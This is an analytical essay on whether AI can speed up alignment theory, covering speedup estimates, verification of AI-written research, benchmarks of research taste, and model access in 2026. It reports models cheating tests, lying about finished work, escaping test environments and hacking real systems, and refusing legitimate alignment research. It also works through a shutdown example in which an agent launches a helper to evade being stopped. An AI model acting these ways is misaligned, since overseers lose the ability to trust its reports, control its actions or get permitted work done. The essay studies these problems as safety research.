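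Mathematicians who look at the field from outside run into the same difficulty. One participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 LessWrong discussion held after Fable's release, thought that many agent foundations problems are either too hard or ill-defined. One ill-defined problem is the search for "counterlogicals", which would describe what follows if some provably false statement were true. They could matter to an agent that asks what would happen if its own program gave a different output from the one it must give. No such situation exists to examine, so somebody first has to argue for a list of properties that counterlogicals should have, which is a philosophical task. A working mathematician in the discussion agreed. Given such a list, AI might well be able to prove whether anything satisfies it.

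AI can produce research questions. Another participant had been writing *Math for AI Safety*, a survey meant to draw mathematicians into the field, and Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems for it, organised into eight research agendas. The page count doesn't indicate how many of the problems matter. One longtime alignment researcher in the same discussion doubted that it is feasible to point newcomers to the parts that matter, because those parts require people to think about unresolved questions for years.

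Judging which unusual ideas deserve a year of work may be a bigger obstacle for AI than coming up with them. When Chen and colleagues made agents accept only methods that an AI judge rated sufficiently new, the novelty score of the winning sycophancy method rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. So AI can generate ideas on request that another AI considers unusual. But in a test called TASTE, models were worse than people at matching experts' choices between safety proposals.

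Some theorists already divide the work this way, supplying the idea themselves and using AI to help turn it into mathematics. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), posted in October, treats a person's present and future selves as players in a game who may work against one another. It builds on an earlier model of self-sabotage by the same theorist, and according to a note at the top, the mathematics was "developed with substantial AI assistance". The post defines several kinds of equilibrium by varying a standard test of whether a player could gain by departing from a plan just once. If this mathematical work used to take months, AI saves a lot of time, but the theorist still had to have the idea first.

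### Whether to fund more mathematical safety research

Cotra expects AI to help less the further a subject is from machine learning, which would mean relatively little help for agent foundations. This seems to be in tension with her suggestion that funders should move towards mathematical safety research if AI becomes really good at mathematics, because money would buy much more progress there. Her interview appeared in February 2026, but she refers to events of 2024 as "last year", so she was speaking in 2025, before any of the results above.

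Her reason for the first point helps to reconcile the two. According to 80,000 Hours, she expects AI to be best at tasks where people can quickly recognise success. Developers can train a model to program by checking whether its code runs. They can also train it to write policy papers by approving the ones they like, but the plans in those papers may not work. Mathematics is far from machine learning in subject matter, but a computer can check its results easily, as it can with programming. This would explain why AI has become superb at proofs while Lorell's team still found it useless for new ideas. A definition of agency is more like a policy paper, because people may approve a polished one that is mistaken.

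The 2026 results meet Cotra's condition for moving money towards mathematics, but they favour research with precise statements to prove. A funder who looked only for work that AI can do might pay for many theorems about definitions that nobody has good reason to trust. Cotra advised people preparing for crunch time to specialise in whatever AI will be worst at then. For alignment theory, this suggests spending money on AI for proofs and people's time on definitions. It also suggests working on the definitions first, since AI can't prove anything about a concept until somebody has defined it.

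Funders may be slow to notice when AI becomes useful for research. Cotra worried that AI could become excellent at mathematics and technical safety while remaining poor at grantmaking, so funders wouldn't see in their own work how useful it had become. She proposed that funders and the groups they support keep testing whether AI can do their work. For theorists, this would mean giving each new model the problems that the last one failed to solve, roughly as Lorell's team does. These tests would also produce better evidence about $m$ than occasional forum posts.

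### What is known about $m$ for theory

No study seems to have timed alignment theorists with and without AI, so any single figure for $m$ is a guess, but the evidence does put some limits on it. AI can now prove a precisely stated theorem much faster than people can, and can succeed where they have failed. Researchers who report on using AI to find concepts describe a speed-up factor close to 1 in March 2026 and no clear change with the next models.

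Suppose proofs, coding and literature searches take up half of a theorist's time. If AI did all of this instantly and the rest stayed at human pace, $m$ would be 2. Soares's chains need an $m$ of 4.2 even with a five-year window, so automating these tasks alone wouldn't be enough. For a theorist who spends nine-tenths of their time on definitions, $m$ would be at most about 1.1.

Fast proofs could also speed up conceptual work indirectly, which would make these limits too low. A theorist could write down a definition and ask AI to find an agent that satisfies it but still manipulates its operators. If AI found one the same day, the theorist would learn something that might otherwise have taken months. The unit distance result is encouraging because the model showed that a plausible claim was false. But the method works only when someone can state both the definition and the failure precisely,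 and some of the worst failures may be ones that nobody has thought to describe.

It is even less certain how long the reports of small speedups in conceptual work will remain accurate. In July 2026, according to Mowshowitz, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. Claude, asked about a 40-day window, put the chance at 0.05% and failed to consider that the question might mean somebody had already found a proof. Anyone who had confidently ruled out rapid progress in mathematics that summer would have been badly wrong by November, and the same could happen with conceptual work. But developers had a test for mathematics that they could train on, and so far nobody has one for good definitions.

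Theory also has to keep up with capabilities research, whose speed-up, $c$, shortens the window. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which he points out includes making better AI. Capabilities researchers can usually measure whether a new model is better than the last. If Yudkowsky is right, the advances that let AI prove theorems will raise $c$ too, and $m$ will keep pace only if AI also becomes good at the part of theory that nobody knows how to score.

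## Whether people could check alignment theory written by AI

Even if AI becomes good at the part of theory that nobody can score, people may not be able to use the results. Developers who can't tell a sound theory from a convincing mistake have to either ignore both or risk relying on the mistake. So a year's worth of AI-written theory adds a year to effective research time only if somebody can tell whether it is right. A proof checker such as Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem describes real AI systems.

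### A correct theorem about the wrong thing

The shutdown button gives a simple (and invented) example. Let $Q(h,a)$ be the score an agent expects from action $a$ after history $h$, which is everything it has seen and done so far. Suppose a theorist requires that, after any history in which the operators have pressed the button, switching off scores higher than anything else:

$$Q(h,\text{off}) > Q(h,a) \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

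The theorem is that any agent that meets this condition and always takes its highest-scoring action switches itself off on its first move after a press. The proof takes one line, since switching off scores highest and the agent does whatever scores highest. A proof checker would correctly accept it.

Suppose the agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and loses 100 if it does anything but switch off after the operators press the button, so that the condition holds. There is a 30% chance that they will press it before the task is finished, and the agent can't influence this. If the agent just works on the task, it expects 7 points. But by giving up 1 point, it can launch a helper program that will finish the task whatever happens to the agent, which guarantees it 9 points, so it launches the helper. When the operators press the button, the agent switches off, as the theorem requires, but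 the helper continues the work they wanted to stop.

The condition covers what one program does after someone presses the shutdown button, but people who shut down an AI also want to stop whatever it set going earlier. The theorist could extend the condition to every program the agent starts, but the agent might still leave instructions where another AI will find them, or pay a contractor to finish the job. Each repair produces a new definition that somebody also has to judge.

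It is also unclear whether a real AI would meet the condition. A trained neural network doesn't come with a list of scores for its possible actions. Engineers could press the button in a thousand tests, but the condition applies to every possible history, including ones unlike any test.

Mathematicians already agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but there is no such prior agreement on a new definition of an agent. AI could prove ten thousand theorems about the condition above without any of them taking the helper into account.

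### Starting with the work people can check

In April 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a way around this problem. He classifies research by how people can evaluate it: research that aims to raise a number, ordinary science that people can test by experiment, and what he calls conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal methods help much. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

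His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can evaluate much of alignment research with experiments or formal methods, about as well as they evaluate work in biology or physics.
2. Companies want AI that is good at that kind of science, so they will put a lot of effort into training and evaluating it.
3. AI can therefore take over this part of alignment research first, while people are still able to catch its mistakes.
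4. The automated research can then find better ways to oversee AI and look inside it, and show how AI trained on tasks that people can grade behaves on tasks that they can't.
5. With that knowledge, people can safely hand conceptual research to AI as well.

Carlsmith was cautiously optimistic that people could build AI that matches top experts at alignment research without first making any major untestable conceptual advance. He treated AI that sabotages the research as a separate danger.

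Anthropic's automated researchers have since made the third step more believable by beating human ideas for fixing measurable failures. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people can give even untrusted AI tasks scored by an easily checked number, since anybody can measure the result. People still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. Some questions are also hard to turn into a number, and one of frmsaul's examples is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Carlsmith's fourth step depends on answering very similar questions, so his plan needs some of the least checkable research fairly early.

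One reader objected that even ordinary science depends on conceptual judgment. The reader had found estimates of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds for how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain chemical signals. Somebody who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements, get the same two answers and conclude that biology is messy. The reader thought that one experiment relied on a hidden false assumption and wasn't measuring reabsorption at all, an idea that wouldn't come from repeating the experiments. An AI trained only on experimental results and proofs might therefore be bad at ordinary science too, unless it happened to pick up conceptual skill.

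Carlsmith answered that he was classifying research by how people evaluate it, regardless of the kind of thinking that produces it. Once an AI suggests that the two experiments measured different things, people can probably test that with another experiment. Companies also have a commercial reason to make AI good at conceptual thinking, because ordinary science needs it.

The reader wasn't satisfied, because people can usually confirm an omission that an AI points out in a theory, but they can't confirm an AI's report that nothing is missing. In the shutdown example, an AI could describe the helper program in two sentences and the theorist would see the problem at once. If the AI found no fault, the theorist couldn't tell whether it had searched thoroughly or hardly at all. The reader had already seen language models fail to mention a serious confusion in a theory.

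Carlsmith didn't see why this was worse than asking an AI for a more efficient way to train models, where people also can't tell what it has failed to suggest. That seems right as a point about getting good work out of AI, but a company that misses the helper program can't stop its AI, which is worse than wasting some computing power on an inefficient training method.

Another reader pointed out that capabilities researchers can always fall back on measures such as revenue, and can usually try again after a failure. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. If so, the ratio $m/c$ would stay below one however hard people worked on automating alignment. He considers restraint on capabilities extremely important even if that automation succeeds.

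### Errors that survive review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute examine a plan similar to Carlsmith's, in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. They worry that people could wrongly believe the plan had succeeded. They set aside the possibility that the AI sabotages the research. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a solution, because people would then at least know they had failed.

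Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones that lack clear criteria for success. People can judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those where human judgment is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research includes many of them. Nobody can safely release a possibly dangerous AI to see what it does, so researchers test weaker models or run honesty tests, and then have to judge what the results imply about the AI they care about.

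Carlsmith's comparison with biology is weakest on whether mistakes can be corrected in time. Biologists also misjudge evidence, but they can usually run another experiment. If developers wrongly decide that a powerful AI is safe, they may release it before anybody finds the error.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but an AI's mistakes will probably be harder to find, for several reasons. Training an AI on people's approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI also makes mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. AI can also write far more than reviewers have time to read carefully.

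Some of these errors are already common. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing the task in 29% of samples. People can catch this fairly easily at present because they know the tasks are impossible, but they wouldn't know whether an unsolved question in alignment theory could be answered.

Errors can also do damage by occurring together. Suppose ten papers each test whether an AI is scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and each has a one-in-ten chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss a scheming AI only once in ten billion times. But suppose they all rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that they all miss the scheming if it is. The chance that all ten are wrong is then

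$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1^{10} \approx 0.05$$

which is about 500 million times higher. A further hundred papers built on the same assumption would not bring it below 5%. Copies of one AI model share their training and much of their way of thinking, so their papers may share assumptions that nobody has noticed.

Alignment theory could reduce this problem. As Bowkis and colleagues note, evidence is easier to combine when there is less of it, and one good theorem might replace dozens of experiments. But the whole assessment would then depend on the theorem's definitions. If there is a 5% chance that those definitions leave out something like the helper program, the risk is no lower than with the ten papers.

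#### Possible remedies

Training AI directly on human feedback won't be enough for these tasks, because people approve of some wrong answers. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two main alternatives. One is to train AI on a similar task that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, an AI that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might get better at designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But people can't measure how well the skill has carried over if they can't grade the harder task. They would need either a theory of how AI generalises good enough to predict the result, or a better way to grade.

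The other alternative is scalable oversight, using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue about a claim until they narrow the disagreement to one point that a person can decide. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. Some of the smaller questions left for people to decide may still be matters of judgment on which experts disagree, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

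The second obstacle should be less serious for theory than for a safety assessment, since debate was designed for deductive arguments. One AI could defend the shutdown condition while another attacked it. If the attacking AI described a case where a helper keeps working, a person would only have to decide whether that counts as a failure to shut down, which is much easier than deciding whether the condition is any good. If the attacking AI finds nothing, however, people still face the problem that Carlsmith's reader raised.

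Bowkis and colleagues also propose condensing a large body of research into a few new papers that people have time to check. To measure how much information survived, a separate AI would try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers. This would save reviewers a lot of reading, but if the original research shared a mistake, the new papers could repeat it and still do well on this test.

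### Whether AI can judge research ideas

People could check more theory if they could trust AI to judge it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking AI models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. On 92 pairs, the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

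An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals, which were all for experiments. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. According to Baig and colleagues, the researchers spent 90 minutes reading and scoring 15 proposals and another 60 minutes discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal.

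The 77% figure makes the labels seem more authoritative than they are. Before any discussion, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues compared only judgments that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about. The final test also excludes pairs whose scores were less than two points apart. People therefore reach 77% on cases chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better, and most choices between research ideas are less clear.

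With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. Fable 5's score is at the top of that range, and since Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, luck could well explain the best result. But Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which suggests some real ability. Most of the models seem to have specific weaknesses that developers could fix. Some changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places, and models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it.

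Being good at other work doesn't seem to give a model this kind of judgment. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

TASTE shows that experts often disagree about which safety research is worth doing, so developers can't simply train AI on expert opinion and expect good judgment. But this evidence doesn't directly measure whether AI can judge alignment theory. The researchers were experimentalists reading proposals for experiments, and a finished theory gives a reviewer much more to examine than a proposal does. TASTE also doesn't show who is right, because a model with better judgment than the researchers would score lower whenever it disagreed with them.

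Zhong, Xu and colleagues avoided expert labels in *IdeaTaste* (2026). They had AI write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the fields' broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. This method uses real decisions that researchers spent months on. It is less suited to alignment theory because publications show what a field chose to work on, and a field that has settled on a bad definition will still publish many papers on it.

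AI does much better when experiments can correct it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models chose experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a separate AI wrote the code. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. This kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Capabilities researchers can use that skill immediately, but theorists can use it only for questions that an experiment can settle.

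### How checking time limits a short crunch time

If people have to check the theory, how fast they check may matter more than how fast AI writes. Suppose a theory has 20 successive steps, and each takes AI one week to write and people four weeks to check. If the AI waits for each check before starting the next step, the theory takes 100 weeks, almost twice as long as a one-year crunch time. Even if AI wrote each step instantly, the theory would take 80 weeks.

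The AI doesn't have to wait, though. Carlsmith suggested that automated research could continue while people evaluate it, and that people would need to intervene only if they found a problem. With four teams checking different steps at once, the last check would finish after 24 weeks. Each fault they find would add five weeks, because the AI would have to discard four weeks of later work and spend one week rewriting the faulty step. Even with two faults, the theory would take only 34 weeks.

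With enough people, human checking needn't delay a chain of research as much as other work done at human pace does. But finding enough people may be hard, because few work on alignment theory, and a team can't judge a later step without understanding the concepts introduced in earlier ones.

A bigger risk is that the teams approve something wrong. Suppose each step the AI writes has a 10% chance of containing a fault, and the teams miss one fault in four. The finished theory then has about a 42% chance of containing at least one fault. If they miss only one in twenty, the chance is about 10%. In a short crunch time, people will be under pressure to check quickly, so they are likely to miss more faults.

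Theory that people have worked out beforehand could make checks faster and more accurate. If it cut each check from four weeks to two, the version in which AI waits would take 60 weeks instead of 100. When AI runs ahead and the teams find two faults, the time would fall only from 34 weeks to 28, and the main benefit of knowing the subject is that the teams miss fewer faults. A theorist who has spent years on shutdown will already know ways that definitions fail, such as through helpers, persuasion and hired contractors, and can test the AI's proposals against each. Ideas that people developed without AI are also less likely to share its blind spots.

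This advantage could disappear if AI's theories use concepts foreign to human theorists. Bowkis and colleagues expect that people may eventually be unable to follow arguments about superintelligence, and no amount of preparation would help then. Expertise can also mislead people, as it did the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether.

People could find out before crunch time how much preparation helps. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in research papers and another team tries to find them. If the papers were on alignment theory, the organisers could compare experienced theorists with good mathematicians new to the field, and record how many errors each group missed and how long it took. If the theorists did much better, somebody would have to train more of them in advance, because a person who needs two years to learn the subject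 couldn't finish within a one-year crunch time.

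## Handing unfinished theory to AI researchers

Theorists can spend the years before crunch time preparing questions for AI and learning to check its answers. Suppose people are five years into a project that would take them 25 when AI becomes able to do research. AI might finish the project, starting from what they have worked out, so those five years may not be wasted, contrary to the short-timelines argument.

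Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, made this case with agent foundations and decision theory especially in mind. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any research, however incomplete, can make a direction clear enough for people to explain it to somebody else.
2. Once AI can do research, people can tell it to work on the directions they can explain.
3. The better they understand a direction, the better they can guide the AI and judge whether the direction deserves its time.
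4. Without such directions, they have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study.
5. So partial progress is worth making in the years or months before takeoff, even on questions that people alone couldn't answer for decades.

For example, a company might ask thousands of AI researchers to make its next model safe. If nobody at the company has thought about what "accepts correction" means, the AIs will pick their own questions, and may well pick ones whose answers can be scored. A company whose staff know about the helper program in the shutdown example can ask for a definition that rules out helpers, and check whether the definition it gets does so.

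Nesov rejects the assumption that unfinished theory has no value. The argument holds even with a two-year timeline and a fast takeoff, as long as AI can do some theory before the deadline.

Handing over unfinished theory may save little time, though. If AI does theory 50 times faster than people, it can redo five years of human work in about five weeks. One reader asked whether some ideas need so much superintelligence to complete that early human progress on them hardly matters. The answer depends on which part of the work people do first. If AI speeds up the search for definitions by only a factor of 1.1, it would need four and a half years to redo five years of that search, which is longer than the takeoff lasts in most forecasts. Early human work therefore saves the most time on the steps that AI speeds up least. Handing over unfinished theory may also get AI to work on a question it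 would otherwise ignore, and that benefit doesn't shrink as AI gets faster.

### How much value survives

The plan works only if AI becomes able to do theory before the deadline, people can trust it enough to use its results, and somebody assigns it to the question. Nesov's readers mostly argued about the last two conditions.

One of them replied that the AI would be misaligned and untrustworthy, and that safety research could hardly outpace capabilities research from an equal start, let alone from far behind. Another thought Nesov was assuming that AI could help enormously with alignment while having little agency of its own. A third saw no fallacy, because current AI fit that description. That answer was stronger in April 2025 than it is now. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that over the summer of 2026, models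 from several leading companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective.

Some theory may be bad to hand over to AI researchers. A reader gave the examples of research on hiding things from AI and work whose quality is hard to judge, reasoning that people should trust an AI researcher's good faith less than a human's. Manheim, who had argued that aligning AGI doesn't align superintelligence, answered that people could still usefully study such topics with AI, but would have to be more careful.

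The reader Charbel-Raphaël thought that short timelines make long-term research perhaps ten times less useful. Charbel-Raphaël didn't derive the figure, but it is easy to reach. If AI has a 50% chance of becoming good enough in time, people have a 50% chance of being able to trust it if it does, and there is a 40% chance that anyone then assigns it to the question, the chance of all three is 10%.

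Whether theory is still worth doing after a tenfold loss in value depends on how much more valuable than experiments it was to begin with. If a year of theory would be worth 20 times as much as a year of experiments without the time pressure, it is still worth twice as much after the loss. If it would be worth five times as much, it is now worth half as much. Charbel-Raphaël was highly skeptical that theory is the better use of time, because it takes hours away from work on current models or policy. But experiments and policy also lose some of their value when time is short, so the comparison should discount them too.

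Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists would like an argument for carrying on as before. That is a good reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't show which step is wrong. The more substantial worry was that current agent foundations may point in the wrong direction, so a handover could entrench bad ideas. Thousands of AI researchers might then spend crunch time proving theorems about a definition that one independent thinker would have rejected. Charbel-Raphaël suggested giving AI less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or how to verify results.

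### Who would put AI to work on theory

Nikola Jurkovic, another reader, thought the leaders of AI companies would decide which questions AI works on. A direction they don't respect would probably get no AI labour, and the human work on it would be wasted. Jurkovic therefore wanted researchers to make their work credible and to agree on how it would help. They might also prepare to supervise AI agents, because for a while companies may need experts to manage AI that is good at carrying out research but bad at planning it. People without recognised credentials or good relations with the companies would be less likely to get those jobs. Jurkovic acknowledged that AI might work out by itself that an unpopular direction is valuable and persuade the leaders of this.

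John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, disagreed. He argued that no company was far ahead and that none kept its best models private for long. If even one company kept selling something close to its best model, outside researchers could use it on whatever they liked, as they already did. He concluded that theorists should focus on learning to use AI researchers well.

Lucas Teixeira replied that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could automate it. Outsiders might make progress, but what matters is whether alignment research keeps up with capabilities research. Wentworth doubted that a lack of computing power would hold alignment research back at all. He also thought developing models and using them are different skills, so some companies would still have a commercial reason to sell access to their models.

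Wentworth's answer on computing power seems right for theory. Soares's four chains would need only four AI researchers at a time. OpenAI was rumoured to be considering a price of $20,000 a month for its most capable models. At that price, four AI researchers would cost $960,000 a year, about an eighth of what MIRI planned to spend in 2026. The price could rise much higher in crunch time. Cotra suggested to 80,000 Hours that funders could protect themselves by owning computer chips, which they would rent out until crunch time and then use for AI labour, or by holding shares that gain value when computing power gets more expensive. Funders who owned chips would still need a company's permission to run its latest models on them.

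Thane Ruthenis gave a stronger reason to expect outsiders to lose access. Once models are very useful for cyberattacks or can run a business on their own, the lawsuits and political pressure alone might outweigh every company's revenue from selling them to the public. Companies might then sell only to large customers whose identities they had checked.

Ruthenis also pointed out that a short delay matters more when progress is fast. A company 90 days behind the leader might be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. OpenAI released those two models about four years apart, so progress would have to be about 16 times faster than it was then. That is within the range of 2 to 32 times that Davidson and Houlden used for automated AI research. Ruthenis wanted an organisation that cares about alignment to build a relationship with a leading company early, so that the organisation could get research-level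 models first and share them with theorists it trusts.

Even if Wentworth is right about access, he doesn't fully answer Jurkovic. A theorist who uses a public model to finish a theory still needs a developer to apply that theory. If the leaders of AI companies don't respect the field before crunch time, they may not have time to change their minds.

### Access in 2026

In 2026 the companies supplied evidence for both sides. Anthropic at first judged its Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release because they were so good at finding software flaws, but on 9 June it released one, Claude Fable 5, to the public with extra safeguards. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*, Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had the strongest cybersecurity abilities, first to the partners in Project Glasswing, its project to help secure important software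 with AI. It planned to add others through a trusted access programme. This restricted access is close to what Ruthenis expected, and for the same reason.

The public version had a less obvious limit. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that when Fable detected a request about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible but did not remove it. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic let itself use its top model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried.

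A theorist is unlikely to run into that limit by asking Fable about definitions of agency, but might when asking AI to test those definitions by training small models, particularly as Anthropic warned of more false alarms while it refined the system. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) mentions reports from inside the AI Security Institute that Claude already refused too many requests for alignment research. The limit is also a problem for Wentworth's argument because people can have access to a model without having access to its full abilities. If a company secretly weakens some answers, an outsider might conclude that AI is bad at a subject when only the public version is.

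Governments can also end access. Security Buzz's *Frontier AI Just Got a Kill Switch for Hackers* reports that a US government directive forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers three days after the June release. Wentworth relies on some other company continuing to sell access, but a government could give the same order to every company in the country.

*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that by August both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing other releases. Amodei then disclosed, in the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. This pause keeps finished models from the public and is separate from the training delay, which postpones a model that doesn't exist yet.

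Customers kept the models they already had, including Fable 5.2, which was only three weeks old when the essay appeared, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. So outside theorists still had a very strong model, and rival companies were still releasing theirs. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing, which would have temporarily narrowed the gap in access between insiders and outsiders. The gap will widen again if staff get full use of a model while the pause on public release continues.

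Some outsiders do have access like an employee's. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators embedded at Anthropic. They assess its models and safeguards, however, and no company seems to have announced a similar programme for outside alignment theorists. Cyber defenders got early access because they had an urgent use for the models and companies had an obvious reason to help them. Theorists would need to make a comparable case, so Jurkovic's advice about credibility applies here too.

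Very capable models are on sale, so Wentworth has been right so far about what matters most to a theorist. But the events of 2026 show several ways access could end just as AI becomes most useful. A theorist who relies on public models should keep the work in a form that somebody inside an AI company could continue.

### How much AI labour goes to safety

If outsiders lose access, progress on theory depends on what the companies do with their own AI. Cotra feared that a company might put only 100 of its 100,000 AI workers on safety. She pointed out that companies say they plan to use AI for safety research but haven't said how much of their AI they will use for it, and that competition will put them under strong pressure to use it for capabilities instead.

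A handful of workers on theory could be enough, even if safety had only 100 in total, whereas increasing that total to 1,000 wouldn't help theory if they all ran experiments. A theorist therefore has more to gain from having some safety workers assigned to theory than from a general increase in the safety budget.

Cotra would like companies to gradually raise the share of AI labour they devote to safety, because a large company rarely makes a huge change all at once. She would also like them to report honestly how they divide their staff, their AI's working time and their training effort between safety and capabilities. A legal minimum would be hard to enforce because, as she told 80,000 Hours, regulators would have to decide what counts as safety research, which would take much more technical expertise than they have.

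Anthropic has shown that a company can move people quickly. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. In November, Amodei said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that these staff came mainly from the teams that build the models, and that the later group included several senior leaders.

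This makes Cotra's fear somewhat less likely to come true, since these people were valuable to the company's main business. But she was worried about AI labour, and Anthropic gave no comparable figure for that. The moves were also largely about security and safeguards, which protect current products, so they are little evidence of whether a company would use AI labour on questions whose answers it might not need for years.

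### What to hand over

Theorists can leave AI a precise open problem, a record of approaches that failed, or a test for recognising a solution. A question Scott Garrabrant posed in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017) shows the strengths and limits of each.

#### A precise problem

Decision theory usually treats an agent as standing outside the world it observes. Garrabrant wanted to describe agents that observe one another, so that the agents are also part of the world. Let $X$ be the space of all possible agents. Each agent looks at one agent and then takes a certain action with some probability between 0 and 1. Its policy is a function that gives this probability for every agent it might see. The function must be continuous, meaning that a small change in what the agent sees makes only a small change in what it does. Garrabrant asked whether there is a space $X$ with a continuous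 map

$$f : X \to [0,1]^X$$

that reaches every continuous policy. Here $[0,1]^X$ is the space of all those policies and $f(x)$ is the policy of agent $x$. If the map reaches all of them, then for every continuous way of reacting to agents, some agent reacts in that way.

At first this looks impossible. If the map exists, some agent $d$ does the opposite of what each agent would do on seeing itself:

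$$f(d)(x) = 1 - f(x)(x)$$

When $d$ observes itself, the equation becomes $f(d)(d) = 1 - f(d)(d)$. This would be a contradiction if agents always acted with probability 0 or 1, but $d$ can satisfy it by acting with probability ½. The usual impossibility argument therefore fails, and the question remains open.

The question is a good one to hand over because a mathematician can work on it without knowing anything about AI risk, and a computer can check a formal proof of the answer. Garrabrant also explained why he wanted to know the answer. A positive answer would be valuable for decision theory, and a negative one would mostly help people work out how close they can get to a positive one.

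In 2020, somebody else posted *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, which claims to prove that no such space exists. The proof uses inner model theory, a technical part of set theory with no obvious connection to agents. An advantage of a precise question is that people can work on it with tools its asker never considered, and AI knows far more of these tools than any one theorist.

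But an AI that saw only the formula might prove that the answer is no and stop there, while one that knew why Garrabrant asked would have reason to look next for the nearest alternative that is possible. He had already posed a harder version in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017). A companion post proposed a solution that uses reflective oracles, which are imaginary machines that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Somebody still has to decide whether agents with such an oracle are close enough to the agents that decision theory is about, and that can't be worked out from the formula.

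Theorists sometimes deliberately leave out their reasons for posing a problem. The post *another concise open problem* asks about programs that predict an infinite string of bits, and its writer chose to "cut off the philosophy, and just give the math", with a link to the problem behind it. This can work very well between people: János Krámer had disproved the conjecture in the writer's previous post of this kind. But it works partly because the person who asked is still there to interpret the answer. In crunch time that person may have no access to the AI, so the handover needs to include the reasons.

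#### A record of failures

A record of failed approaches saves AI from repeating them. In the earlier example of a search for five definitions, one researcher needed 12.5 years on average. If a record correctly rules out two of the four candidates for each definition, the average falls to 7.5 years.

If theorists rejected the right candidate because of a mistaken argument, an AI that trusts their record will never find it, which is the harm Charbel-Raphaël feared. To be useful, the record therefore has to include the counterexample to each rejected approach as well as the verdict. An AI can check for itself that an agent could obey the shutdown condition and still launch a helper, but it can do little with a note that the condition "didn't work".

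*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) falls between a list of problems and a record of failures. It informally surveys why standard models of rational action break down for an agent that is part of its environment. For example, such an agent has to use a model of the world that fits inside the world and reason about itself as one more physical thing. A survey like this leaves more for the AI to decide than Garrabrant's formula does, so it is less useful than the formula if the AI can only prove theorems, but more useful if the AI has good judgment. It is also less likely to commit the AI to one mistaken definition.

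#### A test for solutions

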